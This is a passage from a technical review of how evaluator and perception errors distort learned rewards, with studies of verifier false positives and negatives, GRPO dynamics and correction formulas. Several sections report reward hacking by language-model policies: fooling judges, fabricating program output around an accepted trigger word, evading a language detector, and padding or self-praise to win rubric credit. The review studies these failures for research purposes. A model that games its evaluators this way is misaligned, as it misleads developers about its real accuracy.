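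The underestimates did little harm to the simulated choices, because choosing between two options requires only knowing which is better. All six learning models chose the better pattern about 70–75% of the time. Such underestimates would do more harm to a reward model that had to weigh accuracy against other features.

The Bayesian mixture described the participants best, with an average weight of 0.582 on beliefs and the rest on the category they had just reported. It beat the Q-learning mixture for 43 of the 52 participants, but mainly because it had one fewer parameter. The two predicted choices about equally well, so the evidence that people mix beliefs and categories is stronger than the evidence for how they update. Having to report a category before every choice may also have made participants commit to it more.

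### More learning from uncertain cases, or less?

*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) concludes that people should learn more slowly when perception is uncertain. Someone who can't tell which of two similar pastries they ate should be slow to change their opinion of either. But other research has found larger changes in behaviour after uncertain decisions.

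Lak, Hueske and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, analysed six datasets, each with 5 to 23 subjects, in which rats, mice or people sorted smells, sounds or images into two categories. After a correct and rewarded choice, subjects tended to repeat it on the next trial, mainly when both choices were hard. In rats that switched between smells and sounds, a hard decision about a sound also affected the next decision about a smell. A slow drift in preference for one side could produce a similar pattern, so Lak and colleagues subtracted the bias already present on the trial before the reward, and the effect remained.

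Their main model predicts the reward for a choice as confidence times value, then changes the value in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted reward. A reward after a hard decision is more surprising, so it causes a larger change. The learned value settles at the average reward divided by the average confidence. An animal that is right 80% of the time, and 80% confident on average, should therefore learn a value of 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, the full size of the reward. In simulations, the values settled just below 1. A model without beliefs settled at the average accuracy, much as a learner that trusts the judge's verdicts gives "accurate" a value of 0.923.

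de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, found a similar effect of difficulty in four rats that classified sounds as high or low. Their models describe a movable boundary between the two responses, and the simplest one moved it by the same amount after every reward. Letting the amount differ between sounds greatly improved the fit, and the boundary moved most after rewards for sounds close to it. The rats' final boundaries depended on the ratio of rewards between the two responses, not on the total. Halving the total left the boundaries almost unchanged. The rats earned about 97% of the rewards available to them, so they could choose well without any record of how much each response was worth in absolute terms. The final model also fitted four pigeons that classified shades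 of grey. With eight animals in all, the study says more about the form of the learning than about how widespread it is.

Physiological evidence also supports larger updates. In *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions*, Liebana, Fritsche and Lak (2024) review studies in which dopamine responses to a reward were larger after harder decisions, and in which altering those responses shifted later choices. They argue that trials with a correct answer to a hard question are the most informative.

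The two recommendations can both be right because the tasks differ in what is uncertain. In the striped-patch task, the participant doesn't know which state produced the reward. At a belief of 50:50, a point for choosing red supports both rules equally, so the participant learns nothing from it. In the tasks that Lak and colleagues analysed, the animal knows which side it chose, and the reward confirms that the choice was correct. Fitting includes both influences, since the change in a category's value is belief times surprise. Uncertainty increases the surprise but reduces the credit that any one category receives. A reward learner that is unsure whether an answer is accurate is mostly like the person with the pastries.

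### Does a surprising score change the value or the category?

A learner can respond to a surprising score by changing a category's value, or by concluding that it misread the item. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this choice in *Corrective feedback guides human perceptual decision-making by informing about the world state*. Thirty people judged whether rings were small or large, in 30 sequences of 170 trials each. Coloured feedback indicated whether they were right, but it was occasionally false. They received no other reward.

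One model, adapted from Lak and colleagues, treated "correct" as a reward that raised the value of the response. The other treated it as evidence about the typical size of the rings, and so about where the boundary between small and large should be. Both models predict that someone who hears that "large" was correct for a borderline ring will say "large" more often on the next trial. For a very big ring, the value model predicts a weaker push in the same direction. The evidence model predicts a reversal, because a very big ring suggests that rings in general are bigger than the person thought, which makes the next one seem small by comparison.

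People showed the reversal. The value model differed significantly from the human data on 29 of 60 measures of bias before and after particular kinds of trial, while the evidence model differed significantly on none. Adding value learning to the evidence model did not significantly improve its fit.

This result conflicts more with the explanation Lak and colleagues favour than with their data. They also found that a classifier with a movable boundary and no stored values could reproduce the effect of difficulty. Most of their subjects were animals working for physical rewards, while Lee and colleagues tested people who received only information, so the two sets of subjects may learn differently.

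The studies also differ on what happens when a reward does not arrive. De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues found that missing rewards had almost no effect on the rats' next choices. Lak and colleagues found that responses to errors varied widely between individuals, but had too few errors to explain why. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, "incorrect" was as informative as "correct" because there were only two categories, so either response identified the right answer.

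A reward learner can use rewards to improve its beliefs about what it saw. Suppose someone in the striped-patch task is 70% sure that the left patch is stronger. They know that choosing red is rewarded 80% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if the right patch is stronger. If they choose red and get nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the left patch was stronger to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 37%. The missing reward is better evidence that they misread the patches than that the rule is wrong. But this calculation requires them to know the reward values already. A learner that is unsure of both the patches and the values has to estimate them together, and can keep a wrong value by attributing missing rewards to misperception.

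### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

Beliefs usually come from a model of how the world produces what the learner sees, and that model may be wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci analyze how such an error affects the reward. They assume that a hidden state changes from step to step, as a person's goals might during a conversation, and that the learner sees only noisy signs of it. At each step, the learner predicts the next state, then revises the prediction using the new sign. As in fitting, the reward is the sum over states of belief times value, and each state's value is a weighted sum of its features. The learner estimates the weights from comparisons between pairs of recorded histories.

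An error in the model becomes an error in the beliefs, and old errors carry over into new beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that after t steps

average belief error ≤ error added per step × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α)

provided that α is below 1. If α is 0.5, the total can never exceed twice the error added in one step. They calculate α from two overlaps, each between 0 and 1:

α = (1 − overlap of next states) × (4 − 3 × overlap of signs)

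The overlap of next states is high when the next state depends little on the current one, and the overlap of signs is high when different states look alike. Overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5 give an α of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If the hidden state hardly ever changes, as with a person's expertise, the first overlap is close to 0, α is generally above 1, and the guarantee no longer applies. The beliefs may still be accurate in that case, but this proof can't show it.

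Belief errors then distort the features. If ε is the average belief error, T the number of steps in each history and B the maximum size of a state's features, the feature difference between two histories can be wrong by up to 4 × T × B × ε. The distorted features finally lead to wrong weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the error in the weights is

√d / (ρ × √N) + T × B × ε / √ζ + R × √ζ

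The first term is sampling error. It depends on the number of features d, the number of comparisons N, and ρ, which measures how informative a comparison is when one history is far better than the other. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons cuts this term to a tenth. The second term comes from the wrong beliefs. The third comes from ζ, a constant that the proof adds to handle features that barely vary. R is the largest size allowed for the weights. With the best choice of ζ, the last two terms shrink with the square root of ε, so halving them requires beliefs that are four times as accurate, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce them.

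Zolnouri and Cayci tested the last part of this chain in a simulation with 20 hidden states, five features and histories of ten steps. They generated choices from the correct beliefs, distorted the beliefs by a set amount between 0.05 and 0.30, and fitted the weights using 10 to 50,000 comparisons. Across 100 trials at each setting, the median error fell as the number of comparisons increased, and was generally larger when the beliefs were more distorted.

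The simulation supports the theory's prediction that error grows with distortion, but it is a weak test of the bound's size. Every error was below the bound, but with these settings an error above it was hardly possible. At the smallest distortion, the last two terms of the full formula add up to about 8, while the limits on the weights and features rule out any error above about 4. The measure of error also includes ζ, which Zolnouri and Cayci increased along with the distortion, so the same mistake in the weights counts as a larger error when the beliefs are worse. On a plain measure of distance, the curves for different distortions sometimes crossed, although larger distortions still tended to produce larger errors.

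The theory also assumes that evaluators choose according to the rewards that correct beliefs would give. An evaluator who could see the hidden state would choose differently, and the curvature of the Bradley–Terry formula would add another error, like the shortfall from 2.2 to 1.72 above. Finally, the analysis takes the recorded histories as given, so it doesn't cover a policy that acts on the learned reward and thereby changes which states occur and what the learner sees.

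## What happens when a policy is trained on a misperceived reward?

So far, the answers in the running example have come from a fixed source. A policy in training changes its answers to earn more reward, which can change the mix of true categories behind each of the judge's verdicts. If it does, the learned values of 0.923 and 0.364 are no longer the correct averages.

Suppose training turns half of the policy's outputs into a kind of inaccurate answer that always looks accurate to this judge, and leaves the other half unchanged.

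mean reward before = 0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.364 = 0.80

mean reward after = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.923 = 0.86

True accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.40 because only the unchanged half contains accurate answers. A developer who tracked only the reward would think the policy had improved.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marked accurate | 780 | 890 |
| Marked accurate and really accurate | 720 | 360 |
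| True worth of an answer marked accurate | 0.923 | 0.404 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.117 |
| Youden's J | 0.6 | 0.017 |

The judge is the same in both columns and would still give each of the original answers the same verdict. Its specificity falls only because the inaccurate answers it grades have changed. An error rate measured before training therefore depends on both the judge and the original answers, and it can become badly out of date.

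The policy would earn more reward even if it replaced accurate answers with the new kind. An accurate answer earns 0.867 on average, since the judge rejects one in ten, while the new kind earns 0.923 every time. Accurate answers that the judge never rejected would also earn 0.923, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether the policy will learn to give those or the new kind. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives general conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls.

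A policy can exploit an evaluator's false positives if it can learn to produce them. It cannot exploit false negatives, only learn to avoid them, so it matters which of the two errors an evaluator tends to make.

### Which way do automated evaluators err?

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An evaluator, which is either a program or a language model, checks each answer, usually against an answer key or a set of tests, and gives the policy a reward of 1 or 0. There is no separate reward model, so the evaluator's errors go straight into training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that their direction depends on what the evaluator checks and who built it.

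Rule-based checkers, which match an answer against a key, err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but only 86% of correct answers passed on average, and only 78% on the hardest of four datasets. On general science questions, one of the checkers passed only 47% of correct answers. Correct answers often fail because they use a different unit or notation from the key.

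Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This is a share of rejected answers, so it can't be compared directly with a sensitivity of 86%. In the running example, 80 of the 220 rejected answers (36%) are accurate, even though the judge recognises 90% of accurate answers. When Xu and colleagues trained policies with the checker, it wrongly rejected about 20% of all the answers the policies produced.

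Language-model judges mostly err by accepting bad answers. The next table shows three sets of error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from earlier studies. The values of J are correct only if each percentage is a share of the good answers or of the bad ones, not of all answers.

| Evaluator | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 problems | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
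| Language-model judge, MATH-500 problems | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, other test sets | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The third row is an exception to the usual pattern for models. Its bad answers were artificial corruptions of good ones, and they may be easier to recognise than the mistakes a policy would make.

Some judges also accept text that contains no answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave judges only single symbols or stock opening phrases. On average, o1 accepted 6.0% of these and GPT-4o 14.6%, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. A policy could easily learn to produce such text.

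Tests of computer programs can err in either direction. A test suite checks only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests reject, though inspection showed that only about half of these are wrong. Extra tests that language models write to close such gaps can instead reject correct programs. In one audit, 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

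Errors in rubric grading vary by judge and criterion. On the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, 37.1% of all marks given by Qwen3-30B-A3B were false positives and 1.0% were false negatives. For GPT-5, the figures were 4.4% and 3.0%. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge was right about factual accuracy 87% of the time. It identified 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long, and its total scores were 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy trained on these verdicts could add a lot of padding before the judge marked its answers as too long.

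A deletion test in *MetaRubric* gives more direct evidence that judges credit missing content. Researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model remove everything the criterion required but keep the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. With the general remarks removed instead, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Removing the required content therefore reduced credit, but much less than it should have.

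Nearly all of these rates come from fixed sets of answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the specificity of one judge, which had no answer key, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as stronger models wrote the answers, apparently because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. This resembles the fall in the running example, although no policy was being trained against the judge.

### Random errors and the speed of learning

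If errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on the true category, the policy can't learn to produce or avoid them, so their effect depends mainly on J. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, illustrates why. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

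The average rewards of good and bad answers differ by J, as in the earlier case where only the evaluator misread answers. After the division, good answers therefore have an average advantage J/σ higher than bad ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to derive how fast the share of bad answers, p, changes:

change in p per step = −step size × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

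The last factor makes learning slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, since there is then little to compare within the group. The sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, bad answers become rarer until none are left, so the errors slow learning but don't change the final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps required.

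In the running example, p is 0.2 and σ is 0.414, compared with 0.4 for a perfect judge. If the judge's errors were random, the policy would initially learn at 58% of full speed (0.6 × 0.4 / 0.414).

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and reversing some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

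| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

With a J of 0, good and bad answers earn the same average reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from, and accuracy hardly changed. With a J of −0.1, bad answers earn slightly more, and the policy lost almost all its ability, a steep fall for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy may also write answers that exceed the length limit, which automatically receive no reward and lower the effective J further.

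The experiment supports the predicted direction of learning better than it supports the claim that random errors leave the final result unchanged, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still well below the clean one. With more training, they may or may not have caught up.

### Do false positives cost more than false negatives?

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 percentage points, in favour of the evaluator that rejected good answers. The formula can explain this through σ. When most answers are bad, an evaluator with only false negatives gives very few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. An evaluator with only false positives rewards all the good answers and most of the bad ones, so σ is larger. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula predicts that the policy learns more than twice as fast from the evaluator with only false negatives.

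The same formula implies that the order reverses once more than half of the answers are good. At an accuracy of 80%, learning would be 1.8 times as fast with the false positives as with the false negatives. Rad and colleagues' late-stage results also suggest that false negatives are worse, although the paper cites them as evidence that false positives are. In theory, the share of bad answers eventually shrinks as the inverse square of training time if there are no false negatives, but only as the inverse of training time if there are some.

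Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found mixed results in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where they trained two models on arithmetic from starting accuracies of about 20% and 16%. When the evaluator randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, the models reached 82.2% (Qwen3-1.7B) and 87.4% (OLMo3-7B). When it rejected half of all correct answers, they reached 84.1% and 80.0%. False positives were slightly worse for Qwen, but false negatives were clearly worse for OLMo. The formula is consistent with either result, because both models spent part of their training on each side of 50%.

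False negatives can also leave every answer in a group without a reward, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. Early in training, the checker that Xu and colleagues studied found no correct answer to about half of the questions, compared with 35% for more careful evaluators. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing these false negatives raised the final benchmark average from 51.8 to 54.5.

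### When random errors lower the final result

Many developers also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting version. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the penalty balances the pull of the reward. A lower J weakens that pull, which lowers final accuracy however long training lasts. A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because a policy that learns at half speed may not finish learning before training ends.

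Models also differ in ways J does not predict. In one study described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Another study found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, though part of that loss may have come from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on how far the policy can change in one update.

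One exception is that some policies improve with purely random rewards, where J is 0. Gupta and Joshi report that such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. One group argues that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, in this case a useful one of reasoning in code. A second suspects that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete many of them from their first 60%. A third thinks clipping has too little effect and that gains depend on the strength of the model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a result that the effect varies between checkpoints (saved versions of a model) even on synthetic problems, so previous exposure to the test probably doesn't fully explain the gains.

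### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

The theory of random errors assumes that sensitivity and specificity are constant. In the shift example they change, so a J of 0.6 at the start doesn't predict the fall in accuracy. Egashira and colleagues studied this problem by adding errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums with several terms. They trained each model for 500 steps, then measured how often it answered new sums correctly.

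| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a word associated with code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting a common format did almost no lasting harm, because the models learned to use another one. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to alter its English until the language detector misclassified it. Both then improved at arithmetic.

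The next two errors in the table caused learning to plateau. With the tolerant checker, the false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the rewards within each group no longer differed enough to learn from. The models kept the arithmetic they had already learned but improved little afterwards.

The last error caused a collapse because when the models used the word, they also changed how they answered. They wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output, when they could have inserted the word into a normal solution. Training rewarded this behaviour and made real calculation less likely.

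To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase that the checker always accepted. They recorded how often each phrase appeared before training and calculated its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have under a perfect checker. A positive value means these answers are better than average.

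Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse, while common phrases with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive value could also spread, because training for correct answers made them more common. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to die out. Frequency mattered even between two phrases with almost the same conditional advantage. The first, at −0.13, appeared in 12.8% of answers, and final accuracy was 2%. The second, at −0.14, appeared in 5.9% of answers, and final accuracy was 89%.

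The GRPO theory offers a possible explanation. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the one that is most common at the start tends to displace the others. A wrong answer that the checker always accepts earns the same reward, so it can displace the correct answers if it starts out common enough.

Calculating J separately for each kind of wrong answer also helps. A checker that accepts every correct answer and every wrong answer containing the phrase has a J of 0 for that kind, whatever its overall J. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept the code-related word only 80% of the time, the J for that kind of wrong answer rose to 0.2, and training became much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the J was 0.5 and training was only slightly delayed. In the shift example, the judge accepts every answer of the new kind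 but only 90% of accurate ones, so the J for that kind is −0.1, and the policy would earn more reward from those wrong answers even if they were uncommon at the start. The J for a single kind is only a rough guide, since Gupta and Joshi point out that there is no equivalent of Rad and colleagues' theory for exploitable errors.

A lower initial error rate can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues changed the tolerant checker so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because errors on both sides roughly cancel, whereas a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy towards answers that are consistently too high or too low.

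These were simple sums with artificial errors, but the pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Policies have also found errors in real judges on their own. Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based checker with a small language-model judge that rechecked the answers the rules had rejected. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. They then trained the judge to recognise correct answers better. On fixed test data, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its sensitivity from 0.49 to 0.62, but a policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6% because the policy learned to fool the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which 5 of 10 runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

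### Errors beyond the policy's reach

A false positive that one policy exploits does little harm to a policy that never produces the answer that triggers it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen. This model never wrote the code-related word during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect.

Some triggers are ones the policy can produce but finds hard to hit reliably. When the checker accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The rate rose to around 50% in some runs, mainly when the range was wide or close to the length of the policy's normal answers.

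Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors using the incomplete MBPP tests. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. Over 800 steps, false positives did not become more common in any of the three model families, and became slightly rarer in one. This agrees with the theory of random errors, because the tests still had a J well above 0. Zhang had registered the comparison in advance, so the small difference is harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of measure.

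However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in certain tasks. The policies didn't learn to write more such programs during the experiment, but a more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might. The average error rate would not have shown which tasks were at risk.

### Rubrics under pressure

A rubric gives the policy many separate chances to earn undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three frontier models on a panel rejected it, and weighted each criterion by its importance in the rubric.

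| Judge | Questions | Share of new credit that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise under the weak judge could be an artefact. An inconsistent judge will sometimes credit a criterion that it rejected at the previous check, even if the answer is no better. As the policy runs out of real improvements, these accidental credits would make up a larger share of new credits. But they alone would not explain why the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

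The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but they made similar kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the wrong credits, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted content that was related to the criterion but too general. These proportions hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have earned more reward from the judges' existing weaknesses without finding new ones.

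Even training with a strong judge did not make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. The problem lies mostly in the values the rubrics assigned rather than in misperception by the judge.

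*MetaRubric* reports a similar divergence for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench. Training rewards from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. The stronger judges used the same rubric criteria, so the divergence points to misperception more than to a poorly designed rubric.

### Which biases does a policy find first?

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding one bias at a time. An ordinary judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or self-praise. This bonus works like the extra reward for fluency in the earlier example, where the evaluator's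 errors favoured a feature with no value.

Qwen3-4B was trained in eight runs, one for each combination of four features and two datasets. In six runs, the policy began to exploit the bias within 68 to 478 steps. In the other two it never did, perhaps because the feature was too rare in the kind of answer those runs produced for the policy to come across it.

The policy tended to find a bias sooner when answers with the feature were more likely to be good. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, where 1 means that the feature and success are unrelated. The two biases with odds ratios below 0.6 took 460 and 478 steps to emerge, while the three with ratios above 0.9 took between 68 and 116. There were only six runs, so the relationship could be partly due to chance, but it agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that training for correct answers can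 spread a rare trigger that accompanies them. A policy may therefore first exploit the biases that look harmless at the start because they favour good answers.

How fast the exploitation grew also depended on the policy's ability. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the format. The format bias was the only one that spread slowly after the policy found it. A more capable policy would presumably have learned it faster.

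Among the policies trained for instruction following, those that exploited a planted bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3 on a related benchmark, below the original model's 31.7. Those trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored higher (10.5) than the one trained without a bias (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

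## What corrections exist, and what data do they need?

A judge's verdicts alone don't show how often the judge is wrong, so a correction needs additional data, such as known error rates, a sample of answers whose true categories are known, or several readings of the same answers. Most corrections also assume that the error rates stay constant, which is a safer assumption for a fixed set of answers than for the output of a policy that is learning to exploit the judge.

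### Recovering the true share

In the running example, the judge marks 78% of the answers as accurate. Anyone who knows its sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from this figure, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true share = (share marked accurate + specificity − 1) / J

The result is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.80. The formula works for any set of answers on which the judge has the same error rates. If the judge marked 45% of another system's answers as accurate, the true share would be (0.45 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.25. The true gap between the two systems would then be 55 percentage points, compared with the measured 33.

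Dividing by J also magnifies chance errors. Lee and colleagues, in their work on reporting judge scores, give the variance of the corrected share:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

In this formula, p is the share marked accurate among n answers, π is the corrected share, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled inaccurate and accurate answers used to estimate the error rates. When n is 1,000, the raw share has a 95% margin of error of ±0.026. Correcting it with exactly known error rates widens the margin to ±0.043. If the rates are estimated from 100 labelled answers in each category, the margin is ±0.094. Lee and colleagues recommend splitting the labels unequally. In this case, their rule would assign about two thirds of the labels to accurate answers, but that only narrows the margin to ±0.088.

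If the 200 labels are a random sample of the answers, a developer can also count the accurate ones without using a judge, which gives a margin of ±0.055. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge can beat this margin. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to exceed about 0.71 even in the most favourable case, with unlimited verdicts and a true share of 0.5. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The formula therefore seems most useful when a developer already knows the error rates and wants to score new, unlabelled answers.

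Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on the win rates of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena. They treated human votes as the truth and used a tenth of them as labels. GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts gave a biased win rate for all six chatbots, and the correction reduced the bias for each. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

### An unbiased reward for each answer

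The same algebra gives a corrected reward for a single answer. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted it from earlier work on learning from noisy labels. With a verdict of 1 or 0 and true values of 1 and 0, their surrogate reward is

surrogate reward = (verdict − false positive rate) / J

In the running example, the false positive rate is 0.3, so an answer marked accurate earns 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.167 and an answer marked inaccurate earns −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. On average, these rewards equal the true values:

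accurate answer: 0.9 × 1.167 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1

inaccurate answer: 0.3 × 1.167 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = 0

The surrogate reward for an answer marked accurate is 1.167, although such an answer is worth only 0.923 on average. This is because the surrogate is designed to give the right average over all the verdicts that an answer of a given true category might receive, not to predict an answer's worth from its verdict. Making an inaccurate answer accurate raises its expected reward by 1 under the surrogate, however common accurate answers are, compared with only 0.336 under the learned values.

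With more than two categories, the surrogate rewards are calculated by multiplying the inverse of the confusion matrix by the list of true values. In the earlier example, the judge mistook 40% of excellent items for harmful ones, and the learned value of "harmful" rose above that of "ordinary". The surrogate rewards are 0 for "harmful", 0.5 for "ordinary" and 1.667 for "excellent". The average reward for an excellent item is then 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.667 = 1, and the order is correct again.

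The surrogate makes rewards noisier. Accurate answers all have the same true value, but their surrogate rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. For inaccurate answers, the standard deviation is 0.76. Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the number of samples a learner needs. For two categories, the bound is proportional to 1/J², so it is 2.8 times as large in the running example as when J is 1, and 100 times as large if J is 0.1. They suggest averaging the raw and surrogate rewards as a compromise. An equal mixture would give accurate answers 0.8 more than inaccurate ones on average, with less noise than the pure surrogate.

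The tests used simple control tasks and Atari games with randomly corrupted rewards. In one test with an error rate of 30%, the learner had to estimate the confusion matrix, and its total score over five Atari games rose by 81%. About 70% of the gain came from one game, Carnival, where the score rose from 920 to 4,094. In Seaquest, the score fell from 409 to 262. With only three training runs per setting, the results for single games are uncertain.

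### When the surrogate changes what a policy learns

The surrogate reward may make no difference for a language model trained with GRPO. GRPO centres and rescales the rewards within each group, so replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 1.167 and −0.5 leaves every advantage unchanged, and the policy learns no faster.

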